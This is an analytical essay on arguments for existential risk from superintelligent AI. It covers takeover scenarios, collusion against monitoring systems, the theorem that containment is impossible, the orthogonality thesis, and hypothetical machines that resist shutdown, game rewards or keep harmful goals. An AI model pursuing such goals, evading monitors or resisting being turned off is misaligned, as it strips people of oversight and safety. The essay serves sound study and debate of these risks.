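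Kraus (2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and reports how they defend the third premise. They expect a superintelligence to use simulations, extract far more from existing data, design its technology with wide margins for error, and spend its first experiments on building faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that these methods could bring very large gains in speed. But he doubts they would make it easy to invent the microscopic self-replicating factories in the book's story of an AI takeover, especially for a machine only moderately better than people.

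Definitions help least with the fourth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence as "smarter than humanity collectively", a much higher standard than outperforming individuals, but one that still compares the machine only with humans. Kraus suggests that billions of highly capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence does, and that cheap models could continuously read its messages and memory for signs of a plot. The machine might then be smarter than all humans together but only slightly smarter than the systems guarding it.

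Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people won't know how to keep those other systems on their side either, and that the machines could collude. Kraus answers that even imperfect control of the other systems might prevent widespread collusion. In *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, Collier argues that the book's conclusions depend on a single superintelligence that other systems can't monitor or counter, and that the book devotes very little space to explaining why there would be only one. A definition of the most advanced system can't tell us how far ahead of the rest it will be, which has to be forecast.

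### Prediction, steering and chess

Reason argues that Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion into their definition of intelligence, which their book gives as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world". If intelligence includes steering, then any sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world, and evidence can no longer count against the claim that it is dangerous. Reason points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps can predict a journey time but can't clear the traffic.

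Yudkowsky and Soares explain their definition in an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, by comparing intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares call something intelligent if it does the work of intelligence, whatever it is made of. They do not object to others using the word differently.

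They divide the work in two because prediction has a standard of success that everyone shares. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of rain. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens, she averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting 80% and 0.8 by reporting 100%, so this rule rewards exaggeration. If her score is the logarithm of that probability, exaggerating lowers her average, and reporting 100% would give her a score of minus infinity if it stayed dry. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, her total is also the same whether she treats rain and wind as one question or two. According to the supplement, the logarithmic rule is the only one with both advantages. As forecasters improve by this standard, their predictions become more alike, because they are all predicting the same world.

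Steering has no such shared standard, because it depends on where one wants to go. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome. The probabilities can be checked against reality, but the utility function could be almost anything. Two excellent generals, for example, may agree about the terrain and fight on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a more capable AI will predict more accurately but won't automatically aim at what people want.

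Reason's charge is wrong about catastrophe, as one of its own examples shows. Markets, it says, both predict and steer, and they have brought unprecedented prosperity. If so, something can fit the definition without killing anyone, and catastrophe doesn't follow from the definition alone. The definition leaves open what a system steers toward, how well it steers, and over what range. The chess program Stockfish, for example, steers superbly, but only on a chessboard. Yudkowsky and Soares give a separate argument, which doesn't rest on the definition, that training will give AI systems goals nobody intended. Kraus thinks that argument relies too heavily on a comparison with natural selection.

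The charge has more force about control, because "steering" can mean either skill or success. A skilled driver may still fail to arrive if the road is flooded. If superhuman steering means skill, a superintelligence could still fail for lack of resources, and the argument needs all four linking premises. If it means getting one's way in the world despite human opposition, a superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, and the remaining question is whether anyone will build one. Anyone who switched to the second meaning after engineers had contained a very skilled machine would be saying that it was not a true superintelligence. The supplement's description of Stockfish shows how easily the two meanings can be confused. It says that Stockfish will beat a human opponent whatever the opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". That exception hardly matters in chess, but whether humans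 could turn off a superintelligence is the point in dispute.

Reason also argues that language models only predict, and that the parts that let them act are conventional software that people can inspect. This argument is out of date because companies now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks, so the model itself does much of the planning.

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares again use chess to explain how anyone could forecast what a superintelligence would do. They say they could not predict Stockfish's moves without being able to play as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would win. They conclude that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

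This does answer one common objection, since a person who can't say exactly how a machine would take control may still have good reason to expect that it would. But people are confident about Stockfish because it has played a great many games, under fixed rules, from a starting position where both sides have the same pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws on the record of another chess program, AlphaZero, which lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, and notes that its superiority is limited to fair fights. AlphaZero's rating is about 3,500, and a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Players usually value a rook at five pawns, so at that rate starting without one would lower AlphaZero's rating by 1,000 points to 2,500, roughly the level of a grandmaster. The rate may well change for larger handicaps, but enough extra material can clearly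 make up for a great deal of skill.

Predicting the winner therefore requires knowing something about the starting position. A superintelligence in a sealed laboratory would start without most of its pieces, and one that already ran power stations and banks would start with extra ones. The rules matter too. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out that someone who had memorised every possible game of chess could be certain that not even Stockfish would beat them. Nobody can do this for chess, but people can for much simpler games. Engineers who limit a machine to a few permitted actions are trying to make their contest with it simple enough to check in the same way, though it is hard to do this without making the machine useless.

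### Intelligence, power and gorillas

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate concentrates on the wrong property. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram in which they compare two accounts of how people could lose control. They reject the account in which more capable systems more or less automatically become more powerful, so that safety depends on controlling powerful systems. In their view, a capable system becomes powerful only if people let it, so laws, incentives and institutions can intervene first. They propose measures such as audits, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

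*AI as Normal Technology* argues that humans have historically owed their power to their tools rather than to raw intelligence, and that the idea of superintelligence stops making sense once we separate capability from power.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view after someone asked him what intelligence was. In Patel (2026), *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, he recalls answering that it was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel adds that, by the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel had defined intelligence by outcome without noticing. If he defined it as skill with abstract ideas instead, the link with power would be weak, since physicists don't run the world and Richard Trevithick, who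 invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Patel thinks political leaders are powerful mainly because many people trust them or accept their authority, and so cooperate with them.

These examples show that the most intelligent person need not be the most powerful, but they are weaker evidence about a machine far outside the human range. One of Patel's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If nearly everyone who competes for high office is intelligent enough to do so, other traits will decide who wins, and intelligence will look less important than it is. Similarly, height is a strong predictor of who gets into professional basketball, but it may be a weak predictor of which player scores most, because nearly all the players are tall.

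Writers on AI risk compare humans with other apes to show the effect of a larger difference in intelligence. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the prospect of humans sharing the world with more intelligent machines "the gorilla problem". An online explainer, *AI can win a conflict against us*, uses chimpanzees instead and argues that humans would beat them even if their numbers were equal. It defines intelligence broadly, as any traits that go into making effective decisions. This definition makes it more plausible that intelligence leads to power, but it also means that a machine's success at mathematics or programming is only partial evidence of its intelligence.

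The history of humans and gorillas gives some support to both sides. For most of our species' roughly 300,000 years, people had no power to decide whether gorillas survived. Human brains have changed too little in that time to explain how people gained that power. Tools, larger populations and accumulated knowledge explain it much better, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But gorillas had just as long and never invented guns or chainsaws. Intelligence probably allowed people to accumulate tools, though it took them a very long time. A superintelligence would not have to repeat that history, because the tools already exist and the instructions for making many of them are online.

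Other species fit the comparison less well. In a comment published by The Argument, a reader points to *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. People are far more intelligent than this mosquito and would be better off without it, but they are nowhere near wiping it out. The example shows that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee every outcome one wants. It is only mildly comforting, because a species can survive without being in control. Mosquitoes have survived the industrial transformation of the Earth, but they could not have stopped it. People in their position would be living with a prepotent AI that had failed to exterminate them.

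The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that if power depends on tools and cooperation, as they argue, machines may be better placed than any human to get it. Another of Patel's readers points out that one AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. Genewein and colleagues likewise note that a digital system can copy everything it has learned exactly, and that the copies can keep exchanging what they learn at high speed. Stalin needed millions of people to obey him, but a machine might be able to use copies of itself for much of the same work.

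People may also give machines authority because it is profitable. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete all others through ordinary business, without any single AI outwitting everyone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually but denies that this would make AI a normal technology. Gradual change gives people more time to notice it, but they could still have very little power by the end.

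This reply also depends on linking premises. The copies would need computers, which somebody owns, and would have to cooperate with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards apply when an owner decides how much access to give. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether owners will keep restricting their machines when competitors can make more money by restricting theirs less. Economists and political scientists have studied similar situations in banking, fishing and arms control, and their findings are more relevant to this question than any definition of intelligence.

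### Can mathematics prove that containment is impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid premises of this sort by using a theorem. Their paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to its output. They assume that R can run any program a computer can run. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise.

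Their proof relies on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had a program, Halt, that always answered this correctly. We could then write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program, uses Halt to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text, and does the opposite of what Halt predicts. If we gave Contrary its own text, it would stop if Halt predicted that it would run for ever, and run for ever if Halt predicted that it would stop. Halt would be wrong either way, so a program that always answers correctly cannot exist.

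Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program, Harm(R, D), always says correctly whether running R on D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step if and only if T stops on I.
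4. So by asking Harm about HaltHarm, we could find out whether T stops on I.
5. No program can tell us this for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is valid. It shows that no single procedure can correctly sort *all* combinations of programs and inputs into harmful and harmless. This doesn't rule out determining whether a particular program is harmful. For example, we can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless.

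A problem that is unsolvable in general can still be solved for particular cases, as has since happened with an example Alfonseca and colleagues use. They discuss "busy beavers", very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. In 2016 the best known example with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians didn't know whether about forty rival programs would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for all the remaining five-state programs with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

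The theorem applies to a single superintelligent machine that can run any program, if people can give it any input, because no procedure could then correctly sort all the inputs. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program, memory permitting, and the proof doesn't depend on the machine being more intelligent than people. If it proved that nobody could control a superintelligence, it would prove the same about a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, though people are confident, for practical purposes, that it won't. They say it isn't obvious that such practical safety would extend to a superintelligence, and they accept that computability theory can't settle the matter.

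Alfonseca and colleagues' argument depends heavily on two stipulations. The first is that a control strategy must allow everything harmless. Engineers could run only the programs they had proved safe. They would block many harmless programs, but would never let a harmful one through, provided that their proofs covered every kind of harm. The theorem doesn't rule this out. Engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements, for critical systems such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues object that these methods work only for restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine able to tackle epidemics or poverty would have to be far more complex. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and usefulness and doesn't follow from the theorem.

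The second stipulation is that the machine's language includes an operation that harms humans. A computer whose only output is a small lamp might be able to run any program, but if nobody acts on what the lamp signals, it has no operation that harms humans. The stipulation therefore assumes that the machine already has access to the world, and Sotos said all the danger depends on that access.

No procedure can always tell whether a program will ever reach a harmful step, but we can find out whether it will do so within a time limit, such as its first billion steps, by running it for that long in a simulation. This works only if the simulation contains the same input that the program would receive in use. Nobody can completely copy the input of a machine that takes in the state of the world, so the machine might behave differently once it is released. This is a serious difficulty for testers,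 but it comes from their limited knowledge of the world, not from Turing's theorem.

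## Can "intelligence" mean the same thing throughout the argument for existential risk?

"Intelligence" can mean the same thing throughout the argument if it means skill at finding ways to achieve goals across a very wide range of situations. But the argument then needs a separate premise about which goals a superintelligence is likely to have, because the definition doesn't supply one. A machine that nobody could stop might still have goals that are good for people, so losing control of it would not necessarily be a catastrophe.

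Writers on AI risk usually fill this gap with the orthogonality thesis. The philosophers Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. *Singularity claim.* Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
2. *Orthogonality thesis.* Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. *Conclusion.* Superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

They accept both premises but argue that each is true only in its own sense of "intelligence". The singularity claim concerns general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities raised to a much higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goals a system has. Bostrom (2012) introduced the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning.

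If Müller and Cannon are right, the argument commits the fallacy of equivocation, as does "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark." Each premise is true in one sense of "light", but no single sense makes both true.

A defender might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a machine with the first also has the second. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of the machine's intelligence. Another part, such as the ability to reflect on goals, might still rule out some goals.

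### If intelligence includes reflection on goals

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis implies that a mind with every human ability, and more, could have any goal. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe, because people can question their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, and a machine that greatly surpasses human thinking should be able to do the same. They conclude that the thesis would need "very substantial new arguments" to be credible on this reading.

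The human evidence is weaker than Müller and Cannon suggest. Some people give up bad goals after reflection, but others reflect for years and keep them. To refute the claim that a highly intelligent mind *could* keep a bad goal, they would have to show that none could, and examples of people who changed their minds don't show that.

### If intelligence only finds means

"Intelligence" could instead mean instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that such a superintelligence is possible, but doubt that it would threaten humanity. AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games far better than people do, and they are harmless because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

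Such a program would be dangerous only if it considered the rest of the world. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a computer whose goal is to play the best possible chess. It works out that it needs electricity, more computing power and its own survival, and it might decide that killing everyone is the safest way to secure them. Müller and Cannon say that this computer has stepped outside the "frame" of the chess problem, which they regard as a mark of general intelligence.

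Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep deciding what the problem is as the battle changes. The general may see that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. If a machine can widen its view as a general does, they ask, why would it not also ask whether its goals are worth pursuing?

But the general in this example never questions her goal. She gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war. The example would support Müller and Cannon's case if she decided that the war was unjust and went home. Some generals have done that, but others have planned equally brilliant campaigns without such doubts. The ability to see that a distant fact matters to a goal seems different from a willingness to give up the goal.

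### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the standard argument. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental.

Müller and Cannon listed four ways a superintelligence might keep a bad goal despite its general intelligence, and thought all of them implausible. Häggström responds to each, and in two cases his answer depends on what a word means.

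| Could a superintelligence … | Häggström's answer | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| be unable to reflect on its final goal? | No | The meaning of "superintelligence" |
| be able to reflect on it but not do so? | Perhaps; how often it would reflect is unclear | A loose comparison with people and other animals |
| reflect on it but never revise it? | Yes, with rare exceptions | An argument about how a machine would compare goals |
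| revise it but not act on the new one? | No | The meaning of "goal" |

Häggström says that an inability to reflect would contradict the definition of superintelligence. This goes further than Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in only "virtually all" domains. A machine that surpassed people at everything except questioning its own purposes could still qualify under Bostrom's definition. Häggström has therefore conceded a point he could have disputed, because Müller and Cannon rely on the same definition to infer that a superintelligence could reflect on ethics.

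Häggström uses the word "goal" for whatever a machine acts to achieve. Suppose a machine announces that protecting ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, then carries on making paperclips. On his definition, its goal is still to make paperclips. Someone else might say that it has a new goal and fails to act on it. The choice of definition makes no difference to the danger, because the machine keeps making paperclips either way.

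Most of the work is done by his argument that a machine would keep its goal after reflecting on it. To compare two goals, a machine needs a standard, and a paperclip maximiser's only standard is the number of paperclips. If P is that number, and E stands for the average the machine expects, it will change its goal only if:

E(P | change) > E(P | keep)

A paperclip maximiser would normally keep its goal, because switching to ecosystem preservation would mean making fewer paperclips. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the maximiser, and every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser now expects more paperclips from changing its goal, so it changes.

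This reasoning is sound for a machine that makes every choice, including choices about its goals, by which option yields the most paperclips. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't discover, by some more fundamental standard, that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that its final goal would then have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" all along, rather than to maximise paperclips.

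Häggström's answer resembles the claim that no true Scotsman would commit a crime. If a machine gives up a goal after moral reflection, he can always say that the goal wasn't final. He admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which his critics doubt. The argument also assumes that engineers will build a machine with such a goal, and this premise needs evidence about how they design and train machines.

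Human beings seem to be counterexamples, since they do change their deepest aims. Häggström suggests that people are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any, and so try one after another. Dung suggests another explanation: human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. A banker who becomes a monk would then have changed only his way of satisfying a more basic drive. That may be right, but it is hard to say what the banker would have to do to show that he had changed a final goal.

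### What could a Go-playing machine think?

Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved AlphaGo that still has the single goal of winning at Go. They list fourteen thoughts and argue that the standard case for AI risk makes four of them accessible to the machine and the other ten inaccessible. The accessible thoughts include these:

- I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank.
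- I can't win if somebody turns me off.
- Killing all humans would improve my chances.

These are among the inaccessible ones:

- It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery.
- Stabbing a human hurts them, so I should avoid it, other things being equal.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some things matter more than my winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon are right that the line between the two groups, as they draw it, is arbitrary. The machine has to know that stabbing hurts to predict how people will react to a stabbing. It also has good reason to prefer consistent goals, since a planner with inconsistent ones may undo its own work. People who fear such a machine can accept that it would have these thoughts.

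Häggström points out that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is *weakly* accessible to a machine that can consider whether the thought is true, and *strongly* accessible to one that can also conclude that it is true. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because it can consider anything a person can. But greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that thought is false.

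Another of the ten inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström says that for this machine "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, so the thought is false and the machine is right to reject it. This again relies on a stipulated definition. The machine could just as well take the phrase to mean less pleasure or more suffering in the world, as people might, and correctly conclude that killing everyone would have negative utility.

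Häggström accepts this, and imagines the machine answering in effect "Yes, but so what?" This reply is better than the one about the meaning of "utility" because it allows the machine to have every true thought on the list, so nobody has to draw an arbitrary line. The two sides then disagree only about whether accepting a moral truth would change what the machine does.

### What moral realism leaves open

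Häggström concedes that his case could fail if morality is objective. For that to happen, three controversial claims all have to be true:

- *Moral realism:* there are objective moral truths.
- *Moral cognitivism*, in the form he needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
- *Moral internalism*, in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

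He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would discover that killing everyone is wrong and give up its goal. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but doesn't claim to have refuted it.

Even if the Tall Order is true, people might not be safe. Suppose the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so a perfectly moral machine might replace us with matter arranged to feel more of it. Bostrom discusses this possibility in *Superintelligence* and suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and almost everything else goes to maximising pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, though they don't endorse that view.

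Let p be the probability that the Tall Order is true, r the risk of extinction if it is false, and m the risk if it is true. The overall risk is:

(1 − p) × r + p × m

With invented values of 30% for p, 10% for r and 5% for m, the total is 8.5%. Häggström argues that since nobody can be certain of the Tall Order, the risk is greater than zero and the standard argument's conclusion stands. But a risk of one in a trillion is also greater than zero, and few people would reorganise an industry to avoid it. Häggström puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%, and that figure has to rest on the reasons he gives in a book, not on the mere possibility of bad goals.

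There are also possibilities between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. Stuart Armstrong, who also writes on AI risk, suggested to Häggström that we think of a machine's goal as moving while the machine reflects. The goal could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be a limited number of resting places. For example, two thoughtful people might reflect for years and become steadily more convinced, one that family comes first and the other that everybody counts equally. Developers would then have to start the machine close enough to a good resting place.

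### The argument without the equivocation

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the standard argument. One is to say that no goal is better than any other, so a machine has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They object that people who warn of AI risk have neither stated nor defended this assumption. Häggström replies that these people don't need this assumption. He argues about ethics almost every day even though he is sceptical of moral realism.

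The other way to defend the argument is to say that a machine might understand morality without being motivated by it. Müller and Cannon ask whether a superintelligence could lack motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. But a machine can lack *moral* motivation and still be strongly motivated to win at Go. Müller and Cannon also say that the argument, defended this way, would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. Dung replies that the thesis already meant this, because it is the claim that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning.

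We can now restate the argument using only instrumental intelligence:

1. A machine far better than people at finding means to its goals, in nearly every kind of situation, is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
2. There is a substantial chance that such a machine would have goals whose pursuit would destroy humanity, and that it would keep them after reflection.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

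This version doesn't equivocate, so Müller and Cannon's charge applies to their reconstruction but doesn't defeat every argument of this kind. They acknowledge that there may be a sound one they haven't considered, and they accept that instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly. They have shown that nobody can infer the machine's power from one idea of intelligence and its indifference to morality from another. In this version, the conclusion that the machine would be powerful depends on the linking premises about resources, prediction and defence, while the conclusion that it would be indifferent to morality depends on how it acquires its goals, which is an engineering question.

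### Is the orthogonality thesis trivial?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental reasoning, which may seem to make the orthogonality thesis true by definition, since skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, would not restrict which goals an agent has. An article in Quanta Magazine criticizes Bostrom for never defining intelligence precisely, but says that he worked with a definition of this sort.

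Under this definition, a critic can't refute Bostrom by saying that a mind devoted to paperclips isn't truly intelligent, because he isn't using the word in that sense. But the definition doesn't show that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible. We can define running speed without mentioning leg length, yet leg length still limits how fast a person can run. Similarly, even if we define intelligence without mentioning goals, the process that produces one could also restrict the other.

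Some combinations of intelligence and goal do fail, since a machine whose goal was to be as stupid as possible would not remain superintelligent for long. Müller and Cannon take Bostrom's phrase "more or less" to allow for such paradoxes. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, on which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal in at least one environment, from a strong version, on which they can go together in every environment. The threat involving Mount Kebnekaise refutes only the strong version, because the paperclip maximiser would have kept its goal in a world without the more powerful machine.

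According to Dung, a real refutation would require showing that a system can't have, or can't learn, certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. He offers some evidence against this from reinforcement learning, where engineers can train a program to excel at earning almost any reward that isn't too rare for it to learn from. Some programs have become very good at pursuing a useless goal, collecting points in a video game by going round in circles for ever instead of playing the game as intended.

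This evidence comes mainly from narrow tasks. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train a system to solve a wide range of real problems with an equally wide range of rewards. He also doubts how far his reasoning applies to systems that learn in other ways, because their final goals are harder to identify.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't easily be separated, because an organism learns what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence involves values from the start. This is plausible for animals, but a crocodile's values don't include kindness. Even if every intelligent system must value something, a critic of the argument for existential risk would still have to show that it must value people.

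### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis, if true, is a good answer to anyone who says that a superintelligence *must* be kind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets it modestly, as the claim that great intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. The thesis doesn't establish how likely an unkind superintelligence is, because even if almost any goal is possible, some may be more likely than others.

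Bostrom's geometrical language makes the two ideas easy to confuse. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes" along which agents can freely vary, and statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". But we can plot people's height and weight on axes at right angles even though tall people tend to weigh more. Similarly, it may be possible to build a brilliant paperclip maximiser even if almost every brilliant machine people build turns out to be decent.

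Both sides make this mistake. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study the behaviour of AI and robots, suggests that systems naturally gain common sense as they approach general intelligence. It presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. If the finding is right, a paperclip catastrophe is less likely, but the thesis is only that a machine that would cause one is possible.

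In the other direction, people sometimes argue that a superintelligence will almost certainly destroy us because it could have any goal, and few goals leave room for humans. Like the comparison between prepotent AI and an arbitrarily chosen planet, this argument assumes a random choice, in this case of goals. Developers try to give AI particular goals, though they may fail.

Dung also discusses a better argument for optimism, from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that a mind learns to respond to moral considerations and to other features of its surroundings together, so that damage to one ability harms the other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. His view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as stated, because he doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. But if he is right, systems that become superintelligent will usually acquire moral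 abilities on the way. Dung replies, as he does to Müller and Cannon, that a system can have an ability without being motivated to use it.

### Would a superintelligence be moral by definition?

Dung's reply meets a more ambitious argument, one meant to show that a superintelligence would *have* to care. It uses the same claims as Häggström's Tall Order:

1. There are moral truths, and it is possible to know them.
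2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

Its philosophical premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view in the third step. But 45% favoured the opposite view, externalism. Dung thinks that realists are more likely to be externalists, so fewer people may hold both realism and internalism than the separate figures suggest.

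Many internalists also hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or rational in practical matters, and a machine might be neither. A stronger motive can also override a moral one, as when someone who wants to keep a promise breaks it for money.

Dung shows that the argument fails even if we accept the strongest internalism. Consider an amoralist, someone who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives good moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such people can exist, but say that an amoralist who states "I ought to help" isn't making a sincere moral judgement, because part of what it means to make one is to be moved by it. The same applies to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that its moral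 judgement wasn't sincere, which Dung says "is not comforting".

So this argument has the fault that Müller and Cannon found in the argument for existential risk. A superintelligence's abilities give us reason to think that it would "know" moral truths in the sense of answering ethical questions correctly. But internalism guarantees motivation only if "knowing" moral truths includes being moved by them. The argument therefore has to assume that greater intelligence would also make a machine be moved by moral truths, which is what it was supposed to prove.

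The word "genuine" can hide the same gap in an argument. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align itself with objective values, whether or not its designers want it to. If a genuine moral agent is by definition one that responds to moral truths, the claim is close to a tautology. A developer who wants to know whether a system is safe would still first have to find out whether it is a genuine moral agent.

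Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider instead how intelligence might lead to good behaviour. A machine might treat people well because doing so served its other goals, because it had acquired a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it valued human welfare for its own sake. They judge these routes insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately design for them. The self-interested route would protect us only while it lasted, like the dependence on people that Richards and his co-authors describe.

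### Would it know what we meant?

A more modest hope is that a superintelligence would understand its instructions. In a well-known scenario, programmers tell a machine to make people happy, and it forces everyone on to a drip of dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses to signal reward. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls this scenario incoherent, arguing that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would see that nobody meant this. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier raised the same objection to Yudkowsky's scenario in which a machine trained to value smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them.

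Loosemore's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. When its programmers protested, it would have overwhelming evidence that the drip plan was an error.
3. If it went ahead anyway, it would be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not.
4. A system with such a contradiction at its core could not be superintelligent.

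The main objection, made in a forum discussion named after one of his headings, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, concerns the second step. The programmers made the error when they wrote the goal. The machine can fully understand that they regret it, and revise all its beliefs accordingly, without having any reason to stop. Its goal is to produce a certain state in human brains, and there is no contradiction in its knowing that the programmers want something else and not wanting that too.

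Loosemore's opponents also accuse him of equivocating on "benevolence". He finds it absurd that a superintelligence could believe benevolence might involve forcing people to do something violently against their will. That belief is absurd if "benevolence" has its ordinary meaning, but the machine need not hold it. The belief may be true if the word stands for whatever the programmers' code rewards.

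He has two better points. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he argues that a machine capable of such a blunder would have made similar ones throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent. This is an empirical claim, and it is reasonable for a machine that *misunderstands* people, since such a machine would probably also misjudge how they would try to stop it. It is much less convincing for a machine that understands people but doesn't care what they want, because not caring needn't make its predictions worse.

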